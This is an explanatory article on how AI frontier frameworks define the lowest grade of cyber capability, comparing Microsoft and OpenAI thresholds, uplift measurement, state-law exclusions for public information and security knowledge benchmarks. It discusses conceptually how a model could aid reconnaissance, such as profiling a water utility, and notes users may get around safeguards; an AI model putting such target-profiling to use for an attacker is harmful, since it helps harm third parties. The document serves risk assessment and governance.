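# The lowest level of AI cyber capability: help with public security information

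## What the low level means

Several AI companies grade their models by how much help a model could give to someone attacking computer systems. They publish the grades, along with the safeguards each one calls for, in a frontier framework. Microsoft uses four grades: low, medium, high and critical. Under Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2025), a model with the lowest grade "supports gathering of publicly available information related to cyber security threats", for example by answering questions or generating content, "but cannot meaningfully plan or execute a cyberattack". The current edition of Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* dates from February 2026 and keeps the wording of all four grades. (OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is a separate document with the same title.)

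Microsoft's framework grew out of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, voluntary promises that Microsoft and fifteen other AI developers made in May 2024. Frontier frameworks are meant to catch dangerous models, so companies mostly write down the levels that should cause concern. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, lists the cyber thresholds of six member companies. Only Microsoft's entry includes a low level, though OpenAI had one in 2023.

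### The wording, part by part

"Publicly available information" covers whatever a person could read without special access, such as software makers' security notices, news of break-ins, textbooks, and catalogues of known vulnerabilities. A vulnerability is a flaw in software, or in its configuration, that weakens security. Public information can still be dangerous, because attackers can read a notice about a vulnerability as easily as the administrators who have to fix it. Repeating such information presumably gets a low grade because it adds little to what attackers and administrators can already look up. Microsoft applies the same idea to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, also rating a model low if it answers only with public information.

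In question and answer, a user asks what a term means and the model explains it. In content generation, the model writes something new, such as a summary of recent threats or a leaflet for staff. Content generation is harder to limit, because a model that can write a convincing leaflet about phishing can probably write a convincing phishing message. Phishing is the use of deceptive messages to make people reveal secrets or take an unsafe action. Spear phishing is phishing tailored to one person.

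The last part of the definition sets the limit. Security specialists describe an attack as a chain of steps, from choosing a target to achieving the attack's aim. An early step is reconnaissance, or gathering information about the target. Later steps may need an exploit, which is code or a technique that uses a vulnerability. Planning an attack means working out the steps for a particular aim, and executing it means carrying them out.

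Microsoft does not define "meaningfully", yet the threshold depends heavily on that word because almost any language model can produce a paragraph that looks like a plan. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that the whole industry has this problem. Its members qualify their thresholds with words such as "significant", "meaningful" and "material", and each developer has to judge what those words mean.

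The forum's report also lists tasks that may show a model is nearing a dangerous threshold, including help with attack planning. Its first example of attack planning is gathering publicly available information about cybersecurity threats, which is almost word for word what Microsoft allows at the low level. But the forum counts the task as a warning sign only if the model does it significantly better than other available resources. A model therefore stays at the low level if it finds public information about as well as a search engine does, but might not if it finds and combines that information much better.

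### The three levels above

At the medium level, a model makes a low-skilled person better at simple deception. Microsoft lists phishing, spoofing (faking the identity of a sender or website) and social engineering (manipulating people to get past security). The model helps by automating parts of the work, such as planning and picking out generic targets. The medium level, like the low level, does not include execution.

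At the high level, the model gives people of low to medium skill meaningful help in creating and conducting highly disruptive or destructive attacks, including attacks on critical infrastructure. Microsoft's examples are complex malware (malicious software) and the discovery of new zero-day exploit chains. A zero-day is a vulnerability unknown to the people who could fix it, so no update fixes it, and an exploit chain uses several flaws in sequence.

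A model reaches the critical level if it gives a low-skilled person meaningful help in finding and exploiting major vulnerabilities, or if it enables a well-resourced expert group to develop and carry out new strategies against well-defended systems.

The low level excludes even modest help. A model that gives a beginner real assistance in planning a crude phishing campaign is above it. There is also a gap between the levels. An agent that can break into a neglected website and deface it, but can do nothing more serious, does not fit the low or medium level because it executes attacks, and it does not fit the high level because those attacks are not highly disruptive or destructive. Microsoft also does not define who counts as low-skilled in cybersecurity, although for biological and chemical weapons it describes experts and medium-skilled people by their education.

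The distinction between low and medium matters little for Microsoft's own decisions, because the company can release a model at either level under its ordinary responsible-AI rules. Models rated high or critical need further review and extra safeguards before release.

### How a model gets its grade

Microsoft first screens its most advanced models with benchmarks of general abilities such as reasoning, software engineering and tool use. These benchmarks do not test attack skills, and the company treats them as early signs. Only a model that shows frontier capabilities goes on to a deeper assessment, which ends in a grade, so a weak model can fit the description of the low level without ever being graded. The deeper assessment looks for abilities at the high or critical level, so a "low" grade mostly means that assessors found nothing worse.

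Assessors are supposed to test the model at its strongest, so they may train it further on the task, improve its instructions, or connect it to tools that raise its performance. This matters because the same model can serve as a chatbot or as an agent. A chatbot only answers in text, so a user's lack of skill remains an obstacle because they must understand the advice, type the commands and notice when something has gone wrong. An agent takes over much of that work by running tools and commands itself over many steps, using the results to choose the next step.

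Two studies from RAND, an American research institute, show how large the difference between a chatbot and an agent can be. In *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, people attempted attack exercises with and without AI help, and nearly all of them failed the harder exercises either way. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, researchers gave the same challenges to Claude Code, an agent made by Anthropic, which solved each one in under an hour, for less than US$20 in total. The agent used newer models than the people had, so the switch from chatbot to agent does not account for the whole gap. Still, a grade based on conversation alone could badly understate what a model can do.

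Microsoft first grades the model without safeguards. If the grade is high or critical, Microsoft adds safeguards, such as training the model to refuse harmful requests, and reassesses it until the grade is low or medium. A low grade could therefore describe either a model that lacks the ability to help an attacker or a capable model with effective safeguards. In the second case, a user who gets around the safeguards can still get that help.

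A grade also differs from a rule of conduct, which concerns what a model should do for its users, whatever it is able to do. Kovacs (2026) reported in *Microsoft AI Code of Conduct Sets Cyberattack Boundaries, Chain of Command* that Microsoft AI, the part of Microsoft that builds the company's own models, has a code of conduct that separates defensive cyber research from operational attack capability. Public evidence about ability is sometimes thin. Microsoft AI's technical report *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), for example, describes attempts to provoke harmful answers from a new reasoning model but puts structured tests of dangerous capabilities and uplift outside the scope of the release.

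### Uplift

Uplift is how much better people do at a task with a model than without it. The comparison needs a baseline, namely the resources people could use anyway, such as search engines, textbooks, existing tools and models already on the market. In its simplest form:

uplift = success rate with the model − success rate with baseline resources alone

In an invented example, two groups of 100 people with similar skills attempt the same security exercise. One group has a search engine, and 20 people succeed. The other has the search engine and a model, and 23 succeed. The uplift is 23% − 20% = 3 percentage points. A report could also describe this as a 15% increase in successes, since 3 is 15% of 20. Both figures are correct, but the second sounds more alarming, so a reader needs to know which one a report uses.

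Three extra successes could easily be luck. With groups of this size, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −8 to +14 points, so the result is compatible with the model either hurting performance somewhat or improving it a good deal. A trial would need roughly 2,900 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true uplift of 3 points, and few security trials could recruit that many. In RAND's study, novices with AI completed the easiest attack chain 18 percentage points more often than novices without it, but the uplift estimates for complete attacks were generally not statistically significant.

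Nobody has agreed how many percentage points of uplift count as meaningful, so even an exact measurement would not establish whether a model belongs at the low level. The answer may depend on how many people try. An uplift of 3 percentage points gives three more successes among 100 attempts and 30,000 more among a million. The Frontier Model Forum treats this as an open question, noting that a little help to many novices might upset the balance between attackers and defenders, and so might a lot of help to one capable group.

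The baseline also changes. When Microsoft assesses a model's risk, it considers what the model adds to existing tools and information, including open-weights models, which anyone can download and run. Suppose a free model appears and lifts the baseline group in the example from 20 successes to 22. The first model's uplift then falls from 3 points to 1, although the model has not changed. This is a sensible way to measure what one more release adds, but it can hide a general rise in what attackers can do. If each new model adds a single point to the one before, no release looks important even though attackers keep getting better.

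Time saved is a second measure. Suppose 20 people succeed in each group, but those with the model typically take two hours and the others take three. Uplift in success is zero, but the model still matters because people who work faster can make more attempts. The two measures need to be read together because times usually come only from the people who finished. If a model helps slower people finish, the average time may rise even though everyone is better off.

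### One security notice, three requests

A software maker's public notice about a vulnerability in a common program is a harmless example that shows where the levels differ. The notice lists the affected versions, gives a severity rating and points to an update that fixes the flaw.

At the low level, a model can help a user understand and act on a public security notice. It might explain in simpler words what the severity rating means or whether the problem affects home users, and it could also draft a message asking staff to install the update.

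Next, an organisation might ask which of its 400 computers to update first. A useful answer needs facts that are not in the notice: which machines run the affected version, which of them outsiders can reach over the internet, and which hold sensitive records. Defenders call this kind of ranking triage. An outsider could use the same ranking as a list of targets, and Microsoft puts even generic target identification at the medium level. Both uses require much the same ability, so a test of that ability alone cannot distinguish defence from attack.

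Finally, someone might want the model to act, not just provide information. A defender might want an agent to install the update and check that everything still works, while an attacker might want one to use the flaw before the update arrives. The attacker's use is execution, which the low level rules out. Microsoft's *MAI-Cyber-1-Flash Model Card* (2026) describes a model for defensive work that includes finding, ranking and repairing vulnerabilities. Microsoft trained the model to patch flaws and not to deploy malware, but limits access to customers it has approved because skill at finding and confirming flaws is also useful to criminals.

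The strongest models of late 2026 are far above the low level. As early as March, OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) presented the company's first general-purpose model with safeguards for what OpenAI grades as High cyber capability. The low level still describes weaker models, as well as many everyday requests, whichever model answers them. For example, an office manager who pastes a security notice into a leading model and asks whether to worry gets low-level help from a model with a much higher grade.

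## Where written frameworks and laws draw the line

Microsoft's low level allows help with public information but rules out planning or carrying out an attack. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) was different in that a model could give attackers meaningful help and still get the lowest cyber grade, provided the help had nothing to do with programming.

### OpenAI's low level of 2023

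OpenAI required a model at the lowest level to meet two conditions. Any meaningful help it gave with cyberattacks had to be limited to non-programming tasks, such as translation, data analysis or finding the important parts of confidential documents. It also had to be unable to meaningfully carry out parts of an attack. OpenAI's examples of such parts included turning a known exploit into a working attack, breaking into a system without seeing its inner workings, and moving from machine to machine inside a well-defended network.

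The item about confidential documents made OpenAI's low level more permissive than Microsoft's. Under OpenAI's wording, a model that could find the fifty valuable emails among ten thousand stolen from a law firm was still at the low level, though it would greatly help the thief. Microsoft mentions only public information at its low level, and stolen emails are not public. OpenAI was also more permissive on planning, because it did not mention planning at all. A model that could write a sensible attack plan in plain English, but no attack code, arguably counted as low at OpenAI and would not at Microsoft.

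OpenAI tested social engineering under "persuasion", a category separate from cyber with four levels of its own. A model at the medium level of persuasion wrote about as convincingly as a typical person, which OpenAI noted would significantly help ordinary scammers and spear phishers. The same model could have been graded low for cyber, so the cyber grade alone would not have shown the phishing risk. Microsoft includes phishing in its cyber grades, at the medium level.

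OpenAI called non-programming tasks a sizable bottleneck for attackers, but kept help with them at the low level because the skills involved are "not terribly specialized". Someone with good English and a general grasp of politics or technology can summarise stolen emails. Fewer people can carry out an attack, a skill generally learned from experience. This is a reasonable way to rank skills, since a gang that cannot recruit an experienced hacker can probably still find somebody who reads English. It works less well for volume, because a model can read far more stolen archives than one person can. If reading is what slows the gang down, the model lets it rob more victims.

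OpenAI did not count vulnerability discovery among the abilities that took a model above the low level. It explained that the harm at this stage comes less from finding individual flaws than from building an exploit and using it against a target. Its notes on the high level added that weaker kinds of flaw-finding were already cheap to buy, so a model that offered them would not remove a real obstacle. That reasoning holds only while exploitation stays difficult, because a model that can also write exploits can attack the flaws it finds. OpenAI did count discovery at the high level, where a model could, without human help, find valuable flaws in well-defended systems and prove they were exploitable.

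The boundary between low and medium was unclear. A model became medium if it made professional attackers much more productive on key tasks, and OpenAI's example was a more than twofold time saving. A model that cut the time needed to write attack code by a third would fit neither level, because it gave too much programming help for low but saved too little time for medium. The levels also overlapped, because "identification of valuable information" was a key task at medium, while sorting confidential documents was acceptable at low. A model that cut the search of a stolen archive from ten hours to six was presumably low, and one that cut it to four hours was presumably medium. OpenAI called its thresholds speculative and expected to refine them.

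### How OpenAI dropped the low level

OpenAI removed the terms "low" and "medium" on 15 April 2025. It explained in the change log of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) that the two levels "were not operationally involved" in its preparedness work. This matches the 2023 rules, under which OpenAI could release a model only if its grade after safeguards was medium or below, and could develop a model further only if that grade was high or below. A move from low to medium therefore changed nothing under either rule.

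OpenAI's announcement *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) ties each of the two remaining levels, High and Critical, to a commitment. A High model needs sufficient safeguards before release, and a Critical model also needs them during development. A model reaches High for cyber if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling up attacks. OpenAI's two examples are automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets and automating both the discovery and the exploitation of useful flaws. Finding flaws without exploiting them is still not one of the examples.

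The change left a wide range of models without a grade. A commentary, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, objected that the High threshold requires "automating", although AI might greatly strengthen human attackers before it automates anything. The 2023 medium level covered that case. The objection is a little too strong, since OpenAI wrote that a model removes bottlenecks "including by" automating, which allows for other ways of removing them. But OpenAI no longer has a name for a model that only makes a professional attacker twice as fast.

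OpenAI's baseline also differs from Microsoft's. OpenAI tracks a type of risk only if people could not already cause the same harm, at the same scale and cost, with existing tools, and it gives tools available in 2021 as an example. Unlike Microsoft's moving baseline, a fixed date keeps a series of small steps from going unnoticed. But it gets harder to apply over time, because fewer people remember how they worked in 2021 and trial participants cannot easily go back to working that way.

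The two-level scheme was still in use in September 2026, though OpenAI had announced the month before, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), that it would revise the framework to suit more capable models. OpenAI then graded Astra Critical for cyber in *Path to Astra*, its first model to reach that level.

A bottom level has returned in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. The framework has three tiers for cyber offence. Tier 1 begins much like Microsoft's low level, with assistance equivalent to publicly available resources, but then adds, after "and/or", material technical assistance to active cyber operations that use known methods. Its examples range from questions about publicly documented exploits to coordinated campaigns against several organisations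 and advice that helps a campaign last longer. Microsoft would put some of that help at medium and perhaps some of it higher. OpenAI's lowest tier is therefore much wider than Microsoft's, and models that the two companies place in their lowest grades may be very different.

### What a low grade decides

The difference between low and medium matters very little in Microsoft's framework, as it did in OpenAI's before 2025. Both grades have the same release rule. Microsoft gives every model it screens the same baseline security and adds more at high and critical. It applies safeguards until a model is "low or medium", and the pre-release recommendation to its executives must show that the model meets that standard. The documentation for customers might list tasks at which a model reliably fails, if those tasks would be essential for a high or critical rating.

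Assessors look for high and critical abilities, so low is in effect what is left over. The border between low and medium mostly affects what outsiders learn, because Microsoft promises to publish each model's risk classification. It could also provide an early warning if one model were rated low and its successor medium. OpenAI hoped for something similar in 2023, when it wrote that tracking gradations would help it get ahead of growing threats, but it gave up on this sixteen months later. No release depends on the distinction, so Microsoft has had little reason to define "meaningfully plan".

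Microsoft defines its low level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons by what a model answers, while the cyber definition describes what a model can do. A model is low for weapons if it "either does not respond" to questions about such attacks or responds with information that is already public. Even a model with expert knowledge of chemistry meets this definition if it refuses every question about weapons. Refusing every question about hacking would not be enough for a skilled hacking model to meet the cyber definition, if "cannot" means that the model lacks the ability.

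The difference matters most when safeguards fail, because a grade based on answers doesn't show what a model could do if it stopped refusing. Microsoft grades models both before and after safeguards, and the weapons wording suits the grade after safeguards better. In 2023, OpenAI used yet another wording for weapons, under which a model was low if its information was about as useful as that from textbooks and search engines. A model could give a great deal of information and still be rated low, provided that none of it was more useful than those sources.

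### The Frontier Model Forum's list

Most other companies do not describe the bottom of the scale at all. The Frontier Model Forum's comparison of its members' cyber thresholds, accurate as of January 2026, starts far higher:

- Anthropic's concerns a model that could greatly enhance or automate sophisticated, destructive attacks.
- Google DeepMind asks whether a model gives enough uplift in high-impact attacks to add expected harm "at severe scale".
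- Meta describes outcomes, such as the automated takeover of a well-protected corporate network. One of its three outcomes is widespread economic damage from large-scale fraud and scams, for which convincing text may matter more than hacking skill.

The forum sees agreement forming that AI becomes dangerous when it gives non-experts significant help or carries out attacks from start to finish without a human. There is no such agreement about where harmless help ends.

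On that lower border, the forum's report is in tension with the Microsoft definition it reprints. The forum's first example of attack planning is gathering public threat information, which counts as a warning sign only if a model does it significantly better than baseline resources. Microsoft allows gathering at the low level without that condition. A model that gathers far better than a search engine therefore fits the first half of Microsoft's definition, but if gathering is part of planning, as the forum treats it, the second half excludes it.

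The forum's second example is reconnaissance, which means collecting information on particular targets. The forum lists it among the skills that companies already test, sometimes by measuring how well a model collects open-source intelligence (information from public sources). Facts about a potential victim can be as public as facts about threats in general, but collecting them is much closer to an attack.

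The forum recommends assigning a grade by weighing several kinds of evidence together rather than relying on any one of these tests, and admits that nobody yet knows which combination is enough.

### Three tests and one request

The definitions so far rest on three different tests, which companies mix without always saying so.

The *source test* is whether the information is public. Microsoft's low level for weapons and the first half of its low level for cyber both rely on it. The *function test* is whether the output plans an attack or helps carry one out, regardless of what information it contains. The second half of Microsoft's cyber definition and OpenAI's second condition of 2023 are both function tests. The *uplift test* is whether the model adds anything to the baseline resources. Amazon has one of the plainest versions, "material uplift (beyond other publicly available research or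 tools)", which the Frontier Model Forum reprints.

Suppose a user asks a model with web search to summarise public information about who runs a named regional water company, which suppliers it has announced, where its offices are and what technology it mentions in its job advertisements. A job applicant, journalist, salesperson or insurer might ask for this, and so might someone preparing an attack.

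| Test | Answer for the water company summary | Grade it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Source: is the information public? | Yes, all of it | Low |
| Function: does the output plan or act? | It contains no plan, but the Frontier Model Forum counts collecting information on a particular target as help with attack planning | Low on a narrow reading, above low on the forum's |
| Uplift: does it add to baseline resources? | It depends on how scattered the facts are and what the user could have found alone | Unknown until somebody measures it |

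The source test is the quickest, and a reviewer could apply it by checking each fact against the web. It also misses the most, because it applies to each sentence separately and doesn't measure what the user gains from having them together.

The result of the function test depends on what counts as planning. The summary lists facts and proposes no steps, so most people would not call it a plan. But by doing the reconnaissance, the model has done part of an attacker's work. Microsoft also puts "generic target identification" at the medium level, which makes the case harder to classify. If identifying generic targets is beyond what a low-level model should do, profiling a specific target can hardly be less serious. But the user had already chosen the water company, so the model did not identify the target.

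The uplift test can go either way on the same request. If the water company has a thorough website and a long encyclopaedia entry, the model adds almost nothing. If the facts are spread across forty pages, a person with a search engine might need three hours to collect what the model collects in ten minutes. The person would still succeed without the model, so the uplift in success is zero, but the work goes eighteen times faster. That is far more than the twofold saving OpenAI suggested in 2023 for its medium level, although OpenAI was considering other tasks, not reconnaissance. A list of suppliers falls far short of Amazon's threshold, which is uplift that lets a moderately skilled person discover new, valuable vulnerabilities and automate their exploitation.

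Uplift is the test closest to what people worry about, since a model that doesn't change what attackers can do has not made anyone less safe. The other two tests are substitutes, useful because a reviewer can apply them to a single answer in a minute. Measuring uplift requires a trial with people, or at least a careful comparison with other tools. Microsoft leaves uplift out of its definition of "low" but considers it in the overall assessment, so a Microsoft grade may draw on all three tests.

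### Can public information add danger?

The case for the source test is that repeating a fact anyone can find with a search engine gives an attacker nothing new, while withholding it mainly annoys students and administrators. OpenAI reasoned similarly about weapons in 2023, calling information comparable in usefulness to textbooks a "minimal change from status quo". In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues developed the idea for openly released models. They argued that the right measure is marginal risk, meaning the risk a model adds to what people can already do with existing technology such as web search, after accounting for existing defences. They also found that most research on misuse had not made this comparison well enough to support a conclusion.

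Marginal risk is a sound standard, but public information does not automatically pass it. The simple argument that it does assumes that an attacker who could have found the information would have found and understood it. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) examines this assumption for scientific publishing. It argues that the effect of publishing depends partly on whether attackers would have got the knowledge anyway, and on whether they can absorb and apply it. A fact can be on the web for years without reaching the people who would misuse it. A model might change that in at least four ways.

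**It makes searching easier.** Public facts take time to find, and people give up. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011) describes a related effect called an attention hazard. Pointing to an idea can increase risk even if the idea is already known, because there are countless possible ways to do harm and a would-be attacker does not know which to pursue. A model that tells users which facts matter most does some of that pointing. OpenAI accepted a version of this argument for weapons, since one of its reasons for the medium level was that models might let users learn critical information faster than existing resources do. The effect is probably weakest for determined attackers, who would search anyway.

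**It puts scattered facts together.** Each of the forty pages about the water company is harmless, and few people would read them all. The profile made from them is more useful than any one page and may not exist anywhere else. OpenAI does not treat all such compiling as dangerous. For chemical and biological weapons, it puts a model that gathers public information "within distinct domains" in its lowest tier. The phrase may imply that combining information across domains would count for more, though OpenAI does not say.

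**A model can tailor its explanation to one reader.** It can supply missing background, switch to an easier example, and try again when the reader is still lost. A textbook has to suit thousands of people, so a beginner who lacks some of the background may get nothing from it. OpenAI's second tier for weapons begins at about this point, with help similar to talking directly to an expert, which a non-specialist would struggle to get from the open internet or a manual.

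The source test works worst for replies that correct a user's mistakes. If a user describes what they tried and what went wrong, and a model explains why, every general fact in the answer may be public, but the diagnosis is new. The Frontier Model Forum mentions troubleshooting guidance, along with specialised knowledge and step-by-step instruction, as help that could take a model past a critical threshold if it meaningfully reduces the skill, money or time that attackers need.

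All four effects help defenders too. The administrator of a small school benefits from a clear explanation at least as much as a teenage vandal does, and there are many more administrators. Shevlane and Dafoe pointed out that disclosing software flaws often favours defence, because a software maker can write one fix and send it to everyone, but they warned against assuming the same for other kinds of knowledge. Their distinction applies to two requests that the source test treats alike. A defender can act on a model's explanation of a public security notice by installing the update, but a water company that a model has profiled has no such fix and can hardly withdraw the names of its directors.

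The replies show how public information could add danger, but not that it does. Models also make errors, and a beginner who cannot spot them may end up worse off than with a good textbook. Experiments are needed to measure how large these effects are. In the meantime, it is reasonable to presume that risk is low when the information is public, and this presumption is strongest when a model repeats a single fact roughly as it was published.

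### What the laws exclude

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, put that presumption into law, with nearly the same qualification about form. It requires large AI developers to publish frontier frameworks and report certain incidents. Its central term, "catastrophic risk", means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or certain serious crimes without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

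The California Legislature excluded some risks from the definition. One exclusion covers information in a model's output if the public can also get it, in a "substantially similar form", from somewhere that is not a foundation model (a broadly trained, general-purpose model).

The amended text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses almost the same wording as California's law for both the definition of catastrophic risk and the exclusion for public information. According to the law firm Wiley's alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original act on 19 December 2025 and the amendment on 27 March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

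Under both laws, a foundation model's answer does not count as public until it is also available from some other kind of source. Without this condition, a developer could argue that its model's output was harmless because a rival's free model already gave the same answer. This is stricter than Microsoft's approach, which includes downloadable models in its baseline. Neither law addresses what happens if somebody posts a model's answer on a website, which is arguably a source other than a foundation model.

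The words "substantially similar form" could matter just as much. A court that read them loosely would treat the water company profile as public, because every fact in it is. A stricter court might ask whether anyone could find the assembled profile itself, and might decide that no one could. The same doubt applies to an explanation written for one reader or a correction of one person's mistake. Neither legislature defined the phrase, so for now the exclusion safely covers a model that repeats a security notice but is less certain to cover one that combines forty of them into a new analysis.

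The exclusion hardly matters for low-level cyber help, because such help falls outside both laws anyway. The cyberattack part of the definition covers only what a model does without meaningful human oversight, and a chatbot that explains public facts to a person is not committing a cyberattack, supervised or not. An attack directed by a person is probably outside this part of the definition too, even if a chatbot's help makes that person much more capable. This is surprisingly narrow, given that the California Legislature's findings name AI-enabled hacking as a catastrophic risk. The exclusion matters more for weapons, where expert-level assistance to a human is enough to meet the definition.

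All three tests appear in the two laws. The exclusion for public information is a source test, and the wording about a model's own conduct is a function test. The requirement that a model "materially contribute" to the harm is close to an uplift test, as is a further exclusion for harm from a model combined with other software, where the model did not contribute materially. A risk must pass all of these tests to count as catastrophic, whereas a company that grades a model can decide how much weight to give each.

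Neither the California law nor the New York law requires companies to have a low level or specifies how to define one. Both require large developers, those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, to explain how they set and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk, and both allow several tiers. A company's own wording can still have legal consequences, because the New York State Senate's text counts a developer's failure to follow its own framework as a violation. The state's attorney general may seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Microsoft already uses the two state laws, along with the European Union's AI Act, to decide which of its models to screen. A wrong grade at the high or critical level could therefore be expensive. Grading a medium model as low would be much less likely to cause legal trouble, since Microsoft could release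 it under the same rules either way.

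## Tests of security knowledge by question and answer

The easiest way to find out whether a model knows public security information is to test it on a knowledge benchmark, a fixed set of security questions with an answer key. The model's score, or accuracy, is the share of questions it gets right. A computer can mark thousands of answers in minutes, so AI companies often include these scores in their safety reports. The scores are much stronger evidence about the first half of Microsoft's low level, which concerns help with public information, than about the second half, which concerns planning and carrying out attacks.

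### From documents to an answer key

Tihanyi, Ferrag and colleagues (2024) built the test in *CyberMetric* from more than 100,000 pages of public standards, books and research papers. They cut the text into passages of 8,000 tokens (words or parts of words) and had GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, write ten questions from each, which gave them 11,000 questions. Each question had four possible answers, with one marked correct. Software and human reviewers removed about 4% of the questions as ungrammatical or irrelevant. Three other models then flagged questions where the marked answer seemed wrong, and human experts reviewed those. After more than 200 hours of expert work, exactly 10,000 questions remained.

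Many of the flagged questions were faulty. Some had two correct answers, and others referred to a table that the reader could not see. Some answers were out of date, and others were wrong because a respected source was wrong. Tihanyi and colleagues estimate that 2–3% of the full set, or 200 to 300 questions, still has such faults. Experts checked every question in two smaller sets, of 80 and 500 questions, so scores on those are more reliable.

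Newer benchmarks leave even more of the work to models. For *RedSage*, Suryanto, Naseer and colleagues (2026) collected 28,637 public documents on security concepts, attack techniques and tools, and had large open models write questions from them. A model then checked each question against a list of requirements and scored it out of ten. The researchers kept 30,000 of the questions that scored above eight and inspected random samples by hand. This method produces a large exam with little human work, but if the checking model shares a misconception with the model that wrote the question, the mistake can end up in the answer key.

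### Scoring and guessing

With four options, a model that knows nothing still gets about 25% of the questions right. If a model knows a share K of the answers and guesses blindly at the rest, its expected score S is:

S = K + (1 − K) × 0.25

Solving for K gives the correction for guessing:

K = (S − 0.25) / 0.75

A score of 70% therefore corresponds to (0.70 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 60% after correction. The correction lowers the scores of weak models the most. A score of 40% falls to 20%, while 91% only falls to 88%.

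However, few guesses are completely blind. If a model can always rule out two of the four options, it will guess right half the time, so a score of 70% means it knew only 40% of the answers outright. The usual correction for guessing can therefore still overstate what a model knows.

Scores can also be too low. In the first CyberMetric results, a small Microsoft model called Phi-3-mini scored about 5%, far worse than random guessing, most likely because it did not answer in the form the marking program expected. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) from Reflection, a developer of open models, describes this problem in biology tests. The instructions showed a dollar sign where the answer letters should go, some models copied it, and the marking program treated their clear answers as missing. A surprisingly low score is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks knowledge until someone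 has read its answers.

### What the main sets ask

CyberMetric covers what a security professional might study for a certificate, including cryptography, network security, cloud systems and legal compliance. Tihanyi and colleagues first gave it to 25 models. GPT-4o, then OpenAI's newest model, answered 93.4% of the 500 checked questions correctly, and the best model with seven billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) answered 78.4% correctly.

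The researchers also gave the 80-question version to 30 people, who were not allowed to look anything up. The 19 with security experience averaged 72%, and the best of them scored 89%. Nine beginners averaged 47%. The researchers excluded two more beginners, who scored 88% and 84% and then confirmed that they had used GPT-3.5. Those two averaged nearly 40 percentage points more than the other beginners, but the gap doesn't show how much GPT-3.5 adds to baseline resources such as a search engine, because the other beginners couldn't use one. Answering a quiz is also much easier than attacking a computer.

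WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), introduced by Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) in *The WMDP Benchmark*, is instead meant to measure knowledge that could help someone attack, in biology and chemistry as well as cybersecurity. Specialists wrote the questions, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each one. The questions are a "proxy" because they cover knowledge close to the most dangerous material but leave out that material itself. They also leave out everyday facts, such as that ransomware is a type of malware.

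The cyber part of WMDP originally had 2,225 questions, of which 1,455 (65%) concerned finding vulnerabilities and preparing exploits, often by reading code or recorded network traffic. Only 21 concerned reconnaissance. A WMDP score is therefore almost no evidence of how well a model collects information on a target, though the Frontier Model Forum treats that skill as part of attack planning. The cyber part now has 1,987 questions, according to *ICCU* (2026), a paper on making models withhold knowledge. In *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026), which describes a method of removing knowledge from models, human raters judged that 20 of 128 sampled questions did not concern dangerous knowledge.

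WMDP's cyber questions were hard for the models of early 2024. GPT-4 got 51.8%, or about 36% after correcting for guessing, and the much smaller Zephyr-7B got 42.9%.

Three other sets cover narrower subjects or different formats:

- SecBench has 44,823 multiple-choice questions and 3,087 short-answer questions, in Chinese and English, which test both recall and reasoning.
- CTIBench concerns threat intelligence, meaning information about attackers and their methods. Besides multiple-choice questions, it asks models to identify the type of weakness behind a published vulnerability, predict its severity score and work out which group was behind an attack.
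- SECURE concerns industrial control systems, the computers that run factories and power stations. It tests knowledge of vulnerabilities and reasoning about risk.

Suryanto and colleagues tested a range of models on parts of these sets, CyberMetric's 500 checked questions, and their own new benchmark. The table compares OpenAI's GPT-5 with Qwen3-8B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba small enough to run on a good home computer.

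| Benchmark | Total size | GPT-5 | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberMetric (500 checked questions) | 10,000 | 95.6% | 88.6% |
| SecBench (English multiple choice) | 47,910 | 87.5% | 73.3% |
| CTIBench, multiple choice | 5,610 for all tasks | 76.5% | 62.8% |
| CTIBench, type of weakness | (as above) | 74.2% | 54.0% |
| SECURE (three multiple-choice parts) | 4,072 | 88.7–92.7% | 85.8–88.1% |
| RedSage-Bench (multiple choice) | 30,240 | 88.7% | 81.9% |

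Scores in companies' own reports are similarly high. *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (Krishna, Memelli and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 85% on CyberMetric and on one part of SECURE. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) gives 91% on WMDP's cyber part, up from 79% for Grok 4. Grok 4.20's score is 88% and GPT-4's, from two years earlier, is 36% when both are corrected for guessing.

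### Contamination

Some of this rise could come from contamination, which means that the test questions were in a model's training data. CyberMetric and WMDP have both been on the web, with their answers, since early 2024, and developers train models on huge amounts of web text. A contaminated model can reproduce the correct answer without the security knowledge that the question is meant to test.

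Contamination is hard to define for an exam about public knowledge. CyberMetric is supposed to measure knowledge of the standards it is based on, so a model trained on those standards has no unfair advantage unless its training data also included the exam questions or close copies of them. Li and colleagues also warn that a model that has memorised facts may do as well on a multiple-choice question as one that understands the subject.

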